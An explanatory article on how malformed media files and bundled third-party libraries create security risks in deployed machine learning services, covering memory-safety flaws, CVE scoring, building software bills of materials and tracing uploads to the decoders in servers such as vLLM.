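# Malformed input and third-party libraries: security risks in deployed machine learning systems

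## What a deployed model runs on and what malformed input is

A deployed machine learning system is a trained model together with the software that receives requests, runs the model and returns its answers. Its operators write only a small part of that software. The rest consists of third-party libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for opening image files, handling arrays of numbers, running neural networks or controlling a graphics processor (GPU). A library that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency, or a transitive dependency if another dependency brings it in. Many of these libraries read data that users send, so a flaw in one can let a bad file stop the service, change its answers or, at worst, give an attacker control of the machine.

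Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a stack of 48 open-source projects, chosen so that every job from collecting data to serving answers had at least one project with documented production use. The projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, and transitive dependencies bring the total to 11,508. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on, which an operator does not choose, add another 309 million, nearly four times as many. A company with one image classifier runs far less code than this, since the stack also covers training. But the count includes only direct dependencies for C and C++ components, and it omits GPU drivers and calls to the operating system. It is therefore least complete for compiled code, where malformed input does the most damage.

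### One photograph, from upload to answer

Suppose a birdwatcher uploads a photograph to a service that identifies bird species. The web server receives the request first, and an HTTP library reads it, separates the file from the form fields and passes the bytes on. At this point the photograph is three million bytes and a file name ending in .jpg, and nothing has yet checked that the bytes are a JPEG.

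The decoder runs next. A parser is code that turns received bytes into a data structure, and a decoder is a parser for images, sound or video. A Python service usually calls Pillow or OpenCV to decode images, and those packages rely on native libraries. These are compiled code, mostly C or C++, that Python packages call for speed, and a flaw in them can corrupt memory. The decoder reads the width and height that an unknown sender supplied near the start of the file, reserves memory for that many pixels and fills it in. An image of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels at three bytes each takes 36 million bytes, twelve times the size of the upload.

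An image-processing routine, often from the same package, then shrinks the picture to the model's input size, say 224 by 224 pixels. An array library such as NumPy rescales the pixel values and arranges them as a tensor, a grid of numbers with a definite shape. Here the shape is 1 × 3 × 224 × 224 (one picture, three colours, 224 rows, 224 columns), for a total of 150,528 numbers.

The framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, runs the model on the tensor. It calls a compiled routine for each operation. On a machine with an Nvidia GPU, many of those routines come from Nvidia's CUDA libraries and reach the hardware through the GPU driver. The model outputs a few hundred scores, one per species. The application picks the highest, a small library writes the result as JSON text, and the web server sends back "kingfisher".

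The sender has less control at each later stage of processing. An odd file can make the decoder run code that is rarely used, but every photograph that is successfully resized reaches the framework as a tensor of the same shape. Some services give up that protection. For example, vLLM, an inference server (a program that loads a model, accepts requests and returns outputs), can accept tensors directly from users instead of pictures, which lets the sender choose the shape as well.

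### Three layers, one of them mostly out of sight

The software in this example has three layers. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses this division for the frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. The top layer is the application's own code and the model with its trained weights. The middle layer is the framework. The bottom layer consists of decoders, numerical routines, and parsers for saved-model formats. All three layers run on a Python interpreter, an operating system and drivers, which have their own flaws and version numbers.

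Developers work in the top layer and know the middle one by name. They rarely see the bottom one, because part of a framework's purpose is to spare them the details of reading input. A developer writes one line to open an image, and the contents of the file determine which decoder runs. If a user sends a TIFF, the TIFF library runs, although nobody on the team asked for it or chose its version. It may have come as a transitive dependency, inside another package, or with the base image, a ready-made bundle of system files on which the team built its own container image. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a container image can combine several earlier images and several package systems, and that no single file lists everything in the result.

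### Malformed input, and two things it is not

Malformed input is data that breaks the format or the assumptions of the code that reads it. Much of it is accidental. A phone loses its connection and uploads only half of a picture. Someone taps a voice recorder twice and sends a recording with no sound. A face detector passes the faces it finds in a photograph to a second model that compares them, and when the photograph has no faces, the second model gets a tensor with zero rows, which its programmers never planned for.

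An attacker deliberately exploits the same missing checks that accidental malformed input exposes. The repair is also the same, so an accidental crash deserves a look from whoever is responsible for security. A truncated upload is cut off at a random point, but an attacker can try thousands of variations, keep the one that does the most harm and send it every few seconds.

Adversarial examples differ from malformed input. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a normal sample to which an attacker has added slight changes that people hardly perceive. The file is valid, and the decoder and framework process it correctly, but the model's learned weights still produce the wrong label. Updating a library therefore doesn't solve the problem, and retraining the model doesn't fix a broken decoder. Researchers had given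 adversarial attacks much more attention than malformed input. Around 47% of the work that He and colleagues surveyed was on adversarial attacks, and they called for more auditing of implementations, including third-party libraries such as OpenCV for images and SoX for sound.

A malicious package is harmful code that someone installs by mistake. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes how attackers uploaded a package named torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, in late 2022.

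PyTorch's nightly test builds depended on a genuine package from another index, but pip, the Python installer, gave priority to the package of the same name on PyPI, as that survey (2025) explains. Early in 2026 attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, which stole cloud credentials and SSH keys from the machines that installed it. Neither attack required anyone to send the service a bad file. Defending against such attacks means controlling what gets installed, whereas malformed input has to be handled in the code that reads it.

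### Five flaws

An out-of-bounds write happens when a program writes past the end, or before the beginning, of the memory it reserved. This definition comes from *CWE-787*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. For example, a decoder might reserve room for a row of 100 pixels because the file gives its width as 100, when the row actually holds 120. If the decoder compares the two numbers, it rejects the file. Otherwise, it writes all 120 pixels, and the last 20 overwrite whatever the program stores next to the row, which is called memory corruption. This has no effect if the neighbouring memory is unused, but if it holds the scores for another picture, those scores change. If it holds the address at which the program will continue, the sender of the file may be able to choose what runs next.

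Integer overflow occurs when the result of a calculation does not fit in the fixed number of bits used to store it. An unsigned number of *n* bits then wraps round, keeping only the remainder after division by 2ⁿ. Suppose a program stores image sizes in 16 bits, where the largest value is 65,535. A 300 by 300 greyscale image with one byte per pixel needs 90,000 bytes, but the program computes the size as 90,000 − 65,536 = 24,464. It reserves 24,464 bytes and then writes 90,000, which causes an out-of-bounds write. Modern decoders mostly use 32 or 64 bits, so it takes larger numbers to cause an overflow, but the mechanism is the same. MITRE's *CWE-190* describes a similar case, in which a very large image count produces a very small table. Limiting the width and height before multiplying them prevents the overflow.

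A pointer is a number that gives the location of something in memory, and a null pointer means "nothing there". Suppose a sound format has an optional block for the name of the recording device, and a function returns null when a file lacks that block. If the next line reads the name without checking for null, an ordinary recording without the block crashes the program. According to *NULL Pointer Dereference* (2025) from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, the process usually fails, although the rules of C permit any result.

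Endless loops often come from length fields. Many formats consist of blocks that each begin with their own length, so that a parser can skip blocks it doesn't need. If the length is zero, a parser that doesn't check for this moves forward zero bytes and keeps trying to skip the same block. The process keeps a processor core busy until somebody kills it.

An image file can exhaust a machine's memory even when the decoder's arithmetic is correct. A tiny file can declare dimensions of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, which would take 7.5 billion bytes at three bytes per pixel. A decoder that reserves this memory before checking the size against a limit may use up all the memory the machine has.

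### Why catching exceptions is not enough

Python programmers have a standard way to deal with bad data:

```python
try:
    picture = decode(upload)
except Exception:
    return error("could not read this image")
```

When Python code asks for the tenth item in a list of three, the interpreter detects the error and raises an exception. The server's `except` branch catches it, one user gets an error message, and the server goes on to the next request. Errors in a carefully written native library can be handled the same way. Its C code checks the file and returns an error if the file is malformed, and the Python package around it turns that error into an exception.

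An out-of-bounds write in C raises no exception because nothing checks the bounds. If the write hits memory that the process isn't allowed to access, the processor reports a fault and the operating system normally ends the process. The native library and the Python interpreter both run in that process, so the `except` branch never runs. Every other request in the process is also lost, and the service has to reload the model before it can answer new ones. MITRE warns generally that a language that is safe in itself can still be open to overflows through its interface to native code.

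An immediate crash may be better than a delayed failure. If an invalid write lands on memory the process owns, the program continues with damaged data and may fail minutes later, during someone else's request. An endless loop also raises no exception. Running out of memory sometimes does, but on Linux the system may kill the process first.

### Four results

The most obvious result is that the service becomes unavailable because it crashes, hangs, or runs out of memory or processor time. This is called denial of service when an attacker causes it.

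A deployment can also fail before it serves any users, because incompatible parts of the stack prevent the new version from starting or from loading the model. In *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2022) collected 446 dependency bugs from Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues, across a stack that ran from TensorFlow down to the GPU and its driver. The sample includes only problems that people posted, so it can't be used to estimate how often deployments fail. A model file in a format too new for the installed loader is malformed input for that loader, even if the file is intact.

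Wrong output is harder to notice. A truncated photograph may decode to a picture whose lower half is grey, and the classifier will still return the name of a bird without reporting an error. Memory corruption can also change the classifier's scores. Cesarano and Monperrus regard silent failure as typical of AI systems. They contrast a conventional program, which tends to stop with an error message when a part is mismatched, with a model, which keeps returning plausible answers while its measured speed and error rates look normal.

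The most serious result is takeover, in which the attacker's code runs with all the permissions of the service. It can then read other users' uploads, copy the model or use any passwords the process holds. Xiao and colleagues obtained a remote shell on a sample program, but takeover is usually much harder to achieve than a crash. Operating systems place code at unpredictable addresses, and compilers can add guard values that reveal some overflows. MITRE treats both as partial defences. The program typically shuts down when a guard value is damaged, so even a failed takeover can cause an outage.

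### CVE and CVSS

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of a disclosed software vulnerability. CVE-2025-62372, for example, is a flaw in vLLM. *CVE-2025-62372 Detail* (2025), in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) run by the US standards agency NIST, lists the affected versions as 0.5.5 up to but not including 0.11.1. According to the entry, a user can crash the engine by sending an embedding, a tensor that stands in for a picture or other media, with the right number of dimensions but the wrong size in one of them, whether or not the model supports such input. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) adds that the flaw had been there since vLLM first accepted image embeddings.

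The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions: whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or another user's help, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The answers are written as a short code called the vector, and the score is calculated from the vector. In the current versions, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

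The vLLM flaw is reachable over a network, easy to trigger and open to anyone with basic access. It severely harms availability but does not affect confidentiality or integrity. Its CVSS 4.0 score is 8.3 (high). *CVE-2025-62372*, from the Croatian security response team CERT.hr, lists matching ratings for the same flaw under CVSS 3.1, where the score is 6.5 (medium). Because the score depends on the CVSS version, readers need to check the versions before comparing two scores.

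Neither number describes a particular deployment. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The vLLM flaw has the same base score on a public service with a million users as on a laboratory machine that three colleagues share. Missing information can also raise a score, because NVD assumes the worst and rates a flaw 10.0 when a vendor discloses it without any details.

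NVD no longer rates many CVE records. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would analyse only those that met certain priorities, and would stop routinely adding its own score where the submitter had supplied one. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's disclosures had passed that number by November. The score of 8.3 for vLLM came from GitHub, and the record had no score from NVD.

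CVE totals are a rough guide to where flaws lie. Some records bundle several flaws under one identifier, a practice that the CVE board moved to forbid in September, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Totals also include only the flaws that somebody found and reported, so they depend on where people have looked. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 CVEs in software for large language models, of which 266 (50.3%) were in the application layer, which deals directly with users and outside systems. A short list for a decoder three levels down may mean that the code is good, or that few people have examined it.

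## Listing the libraries in a deployment

When someone discloses a flaw in the TIFF library, the operators of the bird service have to find out whether they run that library, which version they have and how many copies. Nobody on the team chose the library, so they can't answer from memory. They need an inventory, normally an SBOM (software bill of materials), which is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components.

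Building a software bill of materials (SBOM) takes six steps. The team resolves the packages it declared, adds the transitive ones, searches all of these packages for native libraries, and adds the container's system libraries and the accelerator's drivers. It then writes the SBOM and compares it with what the running process has loaded. Tools do the first two steps automatically, but a team that stops there will miss the image decoders, which turn up only in the search for native libraries.

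### Declared and transitive packages

A Python project declares its packages in a file such as requirements.txt. For the bird service that might be four lines: a web framework, Pillow, NumPy and PyTorch. A line that reads `pillow>=11` allows any version from 11 onwards, so the file doesn't show which version is running. Resolving it means picking one exact version of every package, including the transitive ones, so that all the version limits hold at once. This is what pip does whenever it builds an environment, and two builds a month apart can give different results. The finished environment is therefore a better source than the file:

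```
pip list --format=json
pip inspect
```

The first command prints each installed package with its exact version. The second also prints each package's requirements, so the team can work out which package required a transitive dependency. Both should run inside the production image, because a developer's laptop usually has other packages on it.

Tools that work from a repository are less reliable. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared four SBOM tools with lists compiled by hand. On Python repositories, GitHub's tool found 57.3% of the real components, and only 33.7% of what it listed was real. For the components it found, it gave the right version 21.6% of the time. Microsoft's tool listed fewer components and was more accurate. According to *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), it uses pip to resolve a project's dependencies where it can, but for Poetry and Conda, two other package managers,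 it only parses the project's files.

Tools miss some libraries for mundane reasons. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) mentions projects that keep their requirements in a file called install.txt, where tools don't look. It also notes that Python code imports the package opencv-python as `cv2`, so a tool that reads import statements has to know that the two are the same. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes tools that also list packages a project declares but never uses, or needs only for building and testing. These extra entries waste time when a flaw is disclosed, but missing entries are worse because nobody checks the affected library.

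Transitive packages can also bring in old flaws. *PyPitfall* (2025) analysed 378,573 packages on PyPI and found that 4,655 (1.2%) explicitly require other packages with known vulnerabilities. Anyone who installs one of these packages also gets the vulnerable dependency, and may have to override the package's stated requirement to replace it.

### Native libraries inside packages

Most Python packages arrive as wheels, which are zip archives that pip unpacks without compiling anything, so maintainers must compile any C code beforehand. They can't know which libraries a user's Linux system has, so they ship their own copies. *auditwheel*, a tool from the group that maintains Python's packaging software (PyPA), can list the outside libraries that a wheel needs and copy them into it. About half of the packages with such libraries use auditwheel, and the rest have their own build scripts.

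A wheel's metadata has a field for the Python packages it depends on but none for the libraries copied into it. A scanner that reads the metadata finds Pillow and looks up flaws under that name. If the flaw is in libwebp, the library for WebP images, the vulnerability database lists it under libwebp and the scanner finds no match. Larson's *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata* describes how this happened with CVE-2023-4863. Attackers were already exploiting that flaw, and a program could reach it through Pillow's ordinary functions. Users who didn't know that Pillow contained libwebp had no reason to upgrade Pillow.

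In *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) examined the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI. Only 1,878 of them, about 2%, bundle native libraries, but through transitive dependencies these affect 28% of PyPI. The researchers found 14,068 bundled copies under 2,407 library names, and 23 of those names account for a quarter of the copies.

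The simplest way to find bundled libraries is to search the installed packages for compiled files:

```
find /path/to/site-packages -name "*.so*"
```

A typical result is `libavcodec-5696b3bf.so.59.37.100`. The first part is the name of the library, here the decoder library of the video project FFmpeg. The middle part is a tag that the packaging tool added. The number at the end is the version of the library's programming interface, which someone has to match to a release, in this case FFmpeg 5.1.

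That file comes from a 2026 bug report to opencv-python. The project's build instructions had specified FFmpeg 8.0.1 since January, but the packages it published in February still contained the 5.1 series. The reporter suspected that the build had reused an old cached image. Anyone who relied on the build instructions to list the package's contents would have recorded the wrong FFmpeg version. Grype, a common vulnerability scanner, flagged 14 CVEs in this case, so scanners catch some bundled libraries even without metadata. Unstructured, a document-processing project, removed the 14 CVEs by replacing the published package with a build of OpenCV compiled without FFmpeg.

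Some libraries have no file of their own. For example, the maintainers of opencv-python compile OpenCV into the Python module, so a search for a separate OpenCV library finds nothing. Even when a library has its own file, its version may be hard or impossible to find. Alexopoulos and colleagues inspected the 50 libraries that packages bundle most often and found that a text search can reliably identify the version in only 24% of them. In another 66%, a program has to call a function or read a variable to get the version, and the remaining 10% contain no version.

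The version number can be misleading too. Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat often backport fixes, meaning they repair an old release without moving to a new one. A copy of OpenSSL from Debian may have an old version number and still contain the fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested four tools that ignore backporting, and at best 32.9% of the CVEs a tool reported actually affected the file.

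Packaging tools rewrite a library's header but don't change its machine code, so the researchers' own tool, PyXSieve, fingerprints the code and searches for the fingerprint in a database of past Linux packages. A match gives the exact package and its fixes. If there is no match, PyXSieve assumes that the maintainers compiled the library from source, and it calls the library's version function. It identified 94.9% of the copies whose library has at least one CVE. It had 100% precision in the comparison with the other four tools, but this result is partly circular because the researchers used PyXSieve's own fingerprints to establish the right answer for 188 of the 217 files. A better test is the 97 libraries without a match whose origin the researchers traced by hand through public build scripts, and PyXSieve was right about all of them.

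### The container and the accelerator

The container image adds the operating system's libraries, including the C library and usually OpenSSL. `dpkg-query -W` lists them on Debian and Ubuntu, and `rpm -qa` lists them on Red Hat's family of systems. Neither command lists programs that someone compiled while building the image or copied into it by hand, so the team also has to read the build files for the image and its base images. Some SBOM tools, such as cdxgen, cover Linux container images and virtual machines as well as source code.

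The same library may appear in the inventory several times. The bird service could have one copy of the compression library zlib from the system, a second in Pillow and a third in another package. Larson found zlib bundled in 47 of the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. A system update replaces only the system's copy, so the inventory needs the path of every copy as well as the library's name.

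Accelerator software is spread over three places. Nvidia's CUDA libraries can come as Python packages or with the base image. The driver is installed on the host machine, and the container system normally makes its files available when the container starts. A scan of the image therefore won't list the driver, and two machines running the same image can have different drivers. The inventory must include the driver version, which `nvidia-smi` prints, and the Linux kernel version for every machine in the deployment.

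### Writing the SBOM, and PEP 770

The two common formats for an SBOM are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both list each component's name, version and an identifier that scanners can look up, and both record the dependencies between components. An SBOM made only from package metadata leaves out bundled libraries. In April 2025, the Python community accepted PEP 770, a standard that addresses this omission.

*PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) gives the example of Pillow, whose wheel contained 16 shared libraries. The common scanners Syft and Grype detected none of them. The standard reserves a directory inside each wheel, `.dist-info/sboms`, where package builders can put one or more SBOM files. Installers must copy the directory with the package, so a scanner can later read the files from the installed environment. The standard doesn't require a particular SBOM format. It also doesn't add metadata fields, because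 PyPI, pip and the build tools would then have had to update one after another. When Larson rebuilt Pillow with an early version of auditwheel's support for the standard, a scanner found the bundled libraries.

Adoption has started with the build tools. In 2025, Larson reported in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that auditwheel and two related tools had adopted the standard, as had Fedora and Red Hat, and that over 300 projects on PyPI were shipping SBOMs. Even if all 300 were among the 1,878 popular packages with bundled libraries, that would be only about a sixth of those packages. Maturin, a build tool for packages with Rust code, now writes SBOMs by default, according to its manual page *SBOM (Software Bill of Materials)*. Pillow also started shipping SBOMs on 1 July 2026 with *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)*, so Larson's example no longer describes its current packages.

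As Alexopoulos and colleagues point out, auditwheel can list a bundled library in these automatic SBOMs only if it came from a Linux distribution's package, so libraries that the maintainers compiled from source are left out. Maturin's code works the same way, and writes no SBOM for the copied libraries if the package manager recognises none of them. This matters a great deal for media files, because 51 of the 53 popular packages that bundle FFmpeg's decoder library have a copy compiled from source. An operator who finds an SBOM in a wheel may assume it is complete even though it omits the video decoder.

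Pillow's maintainers avoided this by writing the list themselves, and a script turns it into the SBOM. The file shipped with version 12.3.0 (Pillow, 2026) lists FreeType, libjpeg, libtiff, libwebp and other libraries with their versions. It also records that the maintainers added the fix for CVE-2026-4775 to libtiff 4.7.1, which the version number alone wouldn't show. But handwritten lists can contain mistakes. *Generate CycloneDX SBOM at release time via CI* (aclark4life, 2026) shows that a draft described one bundled library as unmodified until a reviewer pointed out the changes. The published file also has no entries for liblzma, libpng or libbrotli, which Larson had found in an earlier Pillow wheel. Either Pillow has stopped bundling them or the list is incomplete. Searching the installed package for `.so` files quickly shows which.

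The team should combine the SBOMs it finds in packages with the results of its search to make its own SBOM. If it can't determine a version, it should say so in the entry. Larson recommends recording such "known unknowns", because a later reader can investigate an entry marked unknown but has no way to notice a missing one.

### Comparing the list with the running process

Linux keeps a list of every file that a process has loaded into memory. For a process with the number 1234, this command prints the shared libraries:

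```
grep -o '/.*\.so[^ ]*' /proc/1234/maps | sort -u
```

The team should first send the service a valid file of every type it accepts, because programs load some libraries only when they need them. Pillow, for example, uses libwebp through a separate module for WebP images, so libwebp may not be in memory until someone sends a WebP image.

If a library appears in the process but not in the SBOM, the SBOM is incomplete, and the library's path usually shows which package it came from. A library in the SBOM that never appears in the process may be unnecessary, and the team can consider removing it. The comparison misses libraries compiled into another file and helper programs that exit before anyone looks, such as a video converter that the service starts for each upload. The team has to find those helper programs in the application's code.

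### Known flaws behind 52 language models

Once a team has listed its libraries, it can look up their disclosed vulnerabilities. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for 52 open-source language models in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. They read the import statements in the models' GitHub repositories and found 482 distinct packages, 94 of them from Python's standard library. The database of the security company Snyk listed 890 vulnerabilities in the 482 packages. About 30% were of high severity and 4.5% were critical.

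Half of the vulnerabilities had existed for more than 56.2 months (4.7 years) before disclosure. The researchers counted from the release of the earliest version that the database marks as affected. If an advisory marks every version before the fix without testing them, the flaw can look older than it is. Even so, a median of several years suggests that a library with no open CVEs can easily contain an unreported flaw. A fix was available before disclosure for 68.9% of the vulnerabilities. For another 28%, the fix came after disclosure, with a median delay of 25 days, and 3.1% had no fix.

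Liu and colleagues also checked the library versions that the repositories specify. They report that 25 of the 33 repositories with a configuration file (75.8%) included at least one vulnerable version. The percentage is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper the number with such a file is 30. It also depends on a strict rule that counted a range like `>=4.0` as vulnerable if any version in it was, although pip would normally install the newest one. The exact version requirements are better evidence, and 19.8% of them named a vulnerable version. StarCoder, a model for writing code, required version 4.28.1 of the transformers library, which had known vulnerabilities.

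Only 9 of the 52 repositories contained public, merged changes that addressed a vulnerability. Of these 100 changes, 79 upgraded a dependency, typically 11 days after the fixed version came out.

These figures are limited evidence about deployed services. The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the vulnerabilities, or whether the models' code calls the flawed functions. The total of 890 covers all versions of each package, including versions that no repository used. Import statements show only what a repository's own code calls, so most transitive packages and all bundled libraries are missing. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities. A service can run a model without Django, which is a website framework, or Ansible, which is a tool for administering servers.

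The paper also gives inconsistent figures for denial of service, which is 32.5% of the vulnerabilities in its conclusion but 29.4% (262 of 890) in its table. The table separately lists 24 cases in which a slow text search causes the denial of service. Including them raises the share to 32.1%, which still doesn't match the conclusion. Denial of service is the largest category either way, followed by out-of-bounds errors with 62 cases.

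### How much a longer list adds to the risk

Since flaws can remain undisclosed for years, the number of libraries matters even when none of them has an open CVE. Attack surface is the term for all the code that an attacker could try to exploit. Suppose that each library has a probability *p* of containing a serious unknown flaw, and that the libraries are independent of each other. The probability that none of *n* libraries has such a flaw is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one is

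1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Xiao and colleagues counted 137 libraries for the framework Caffe in 2017. If *p* = 1%, the chance that at least one of them has a serious flaw is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%. With 10 libraries, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The 1% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 137 libraries, the chance is about 13% if *p* = 0.1% and more than 99% if *p* = 5%.

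Real flaws are spread unevenly across packages. Liu and colleagues measured a Gini coefficient of 0.81, where 0 means every package has the same number of vulnerabilities and a value close to 1 means a single package has nearly all of them. Suppose instead that 10 of the 137 libraries have a 12% chance each of containing a flaw and the other 127 have a 0.13% chance each. The average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one flaw is 76%, almost the same as before. Removing the 10 risky libraries lowers that chance to 15%, while removing the other 127 lowers it only to 72%. Shortening the list therefore helps most when it removes the risky libraries. For a service that reads uploads, a rarely used decoder is a better candidate for removal than a package that formats dates.

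Past vulnerability counts are an imperfect guide to which libraries those are, because they also depend on where people have looked. TensorFlow accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021 in the packages that Liu and colleagues studied.

The libraries aren't independent either. If the 137 entries include duplicates and there are only 60 different libraries, the formula gives 45% instead of 75%. But one flaw then affects several copies, and the team has to replace each of them. Libraries can also share a flaw because one project borrowed code from another, or because the same people wrote both and made the same mistake twice.

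The formula also counts flaws that no user can trigger. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 3,831 packages that required a vulnerable version of a dependency and found only 312 whose own code could reach the flawed function. If uploads to the bird service reach 20 of its 137 libraries, and each library has a 1% chance of containing a serious unknown flaw, the chance that at least one of the 20 contains such a flaw is about 18%. The SBOM lists all 137, so the team has to find the 20 by following each type of file from the upload to the code that decodes it.

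## Tracing image, sound and video files to the code that decodes them

The team traces one kind of file at a time to find which libraries an upload can reach. It starts at the server's network endpoints, which are addresses, such as `/identify`, that accept requests. For each endpoint that takes media, the team lists every way a file can arrive, the package that opens it and the native library that decodes it.

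Suppose the bird service now also takes recordings of birdsong and links to videos. Its map might look like this:

| How the file arrives | Package that opens it | Native library that decodes it | Intended formats | Accepted formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, uploaded | Pillow | libjpeg, libtiff, libwebp and others | JPEG | Everything this copy of Pillow can open |
| Recording, uploaded | soundfile | libsndfile | WAV | WAV, FLAC, Ogg and others |
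| Video, fetched from a link | OpenCV | FFmpeg, bundled with OpenCV | MP4 | Everything compiled into that copy of FFmpeg |

In every row, the service accepts more formats than the team intended. Each extra format lets a stranger run another decoder by sending a file in that format.

### From the endpoint to the decoder

The list of endpoints should come from the running server, because a web framework or inference server can add endpoints that nobody on the team wrote. The team can then search the server's code for the packages that open media:

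```
grep -rnE "cv2|PIL|import av|soundfile|librosa|decord|torchcodec" /path/to/server/code
```

Here `cv2` is OpenCV, `PIL` is Pillow and `av` is PyAV, a Python package for FFmpeg. Some matches will be irrelevant, but the rest show where a file passes from the server's code into a decoder. Two more commands print what the installed copies can read:

```
python -m PIL
python -c "import cv2; print(cv2.getBuildInformation())"
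```

The output for OpenCV includes the versions of its bundled FFmpeg libraries, which the package list omits. Finally, the team sends a valid file along each path and checks which libraries the process has loaded.

The code that decodes a media file depends on the inference server and the type of media. *Additional Media Decoders*, a manual page for NVIDIA's serving software Dynamo, lists the packages that decode formats its standard container images can't handle. On the inference server vLLM, OpenCV decodes such video and PyAV decodes such audio. SGLang, another inference server, uses decord2 for video. Each of these packages contains its own copy of FFmpeg, so a vLLM server that accepts both video and audio can have two copies, possibly of different versions. Dynamo can also decode video in its front end, before the request reaches the inference server, using another copy of FFmpeg.

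One endpoint may need several rows because it can decode the same kind of media in different ways. vLLM accepts a video either as an ordinary file or as a series of JPEG images encoded as text in the request. The code for ordinary files read at most 32 frames by default, but the code for JPEG series had no limit, according to the vulnerability tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS. A decoded frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 6.2 million bytes, so 32 frames take about 200 million bytes and 5,000 frames take about 31 billion, enough to exhaust the memory of many servers. Testing the endpoint with an MP4 file would have missed the flaw, which affected versions from 0.7.0 up to but not including 0.19.0.

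### Files the server fetches

When a request contains a link, the server downloads the file itself. A size limit on uploads doesn't apply to that file, because the request is only a few hundred bytes long. The person who controls the linked site can also return a different file each time. If one program downloads the file to check it and another downloads it again to decode it, the decoder may receive an unchecked file.

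A parser also has to read the link itself. vLLM has a setting that restricts which hosts it may download from. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779* explains that vLLM read links with two Python libraries that interpreted backslashes differently, so a link could pass the check for one host and lead to another. This let a user make the server send requests to machines on the operator's internal network, an attack called server-side request forgery. In a cluster, those machines can include the one that manages the inference servers, and sending it false reports could destabilise the whole system. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

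For a link, the map should therefore include the code that checks the address, the code that downloads from it, and the decoder. The row should also record which internal machines the server can reach, since that determines how much harm a bad address can do.

### Formats nobody meant to support

Checking that a file name ends in .jpg doesn't restrict the format, because image libraries usually identify a file by its first few bytes. Upgrading an image library, even just to get a bug fix, can also let users send new formats without any change to the application. According to OpenCV's *Releases*, version 4.12.0.88 of the Python package, from July 2025, turned on GIF support by default and added libavif for AVIF images on Linux and macOS.

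An MP4 or similar video file is a container, and the pictures inside it can use any of several compression methods, called codecs. FFmpeg reads the name of the codec from the file and runs the matching decoder, which may be for a format that most people associate with still pictures, such as JPEG 2000. An entry of "MP4" in the operator's map therefore doesn't identify which decoders can run.

One solution is to install fewer decoders. Nvidia builds the FFmpeg in Dynamo's container images to decode only VP8 and VP9 video. The GPU's video hardware decodes H.264 and H.265, the most common codecs, and operators must install a separate package to accept anything else. That package contains a full set of media libraries, which aren't covered by the scan Nvidia ran when it built the image. Nvidia therefore recommends adding the package to a new image, which the operator can review and scan before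 deployment. Operators can also convert incoming video to VP9 first, but the converter still has to decode the original file.

### Three frameworks in 2017

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues examined three frameworks of the time and the sample applications that came with them. They counted the libraries as follows:

| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies | Method of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe 1.0 | More than 127,000 | 137 | Compiled libraries listed by the Linux tool `ldd` |
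| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | More than 887,000 | 97 | Python modules that the code imports |
| Torch7 | More than 590,000 | 48 | Lua modules that the code requires |

These numbers don't show that Caffe depended on more software than TensorFlow. `ldd` lists the compiled libraries a program needs when it starts, including transitive ones, but a count of imported modules leaves them out. The researchers also chose a version of Torch7 with OpenCV added, because the default version could open only a few image formats.

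They described three attack surfaces, using a program that recognises handwritten digits as the example. An attacker can send a malformed image to the finished application, put bad samples into the training data, or publish a model file that others download. Training data and models can be harmful without any software flaw, but a flaw in the code that reads them makes the harm easier to hide.

The researchers noticed that frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes read the same file differently. Someone who checks a training set by eye may therefore approve a picture that the model receives in a different form. The problem still exists and also affects live requests. Phones often store a photograph sideways, with a note on which way to turn it. *PYSEC-2026-3406*, an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes how vLLM ignored that note, so the model received the picture on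 its side. Transparent areas could also become solid colour, which exposed hidden elements to the model. For audio, vLLM relied on the library librosa, which by default merged channels by averaging them equally, whereas an international standard gives them different weights. The NixOS tracker notes that the model could therefore receive something different from what a person would hear when playing the same file. vLLM has since fixed both problems.

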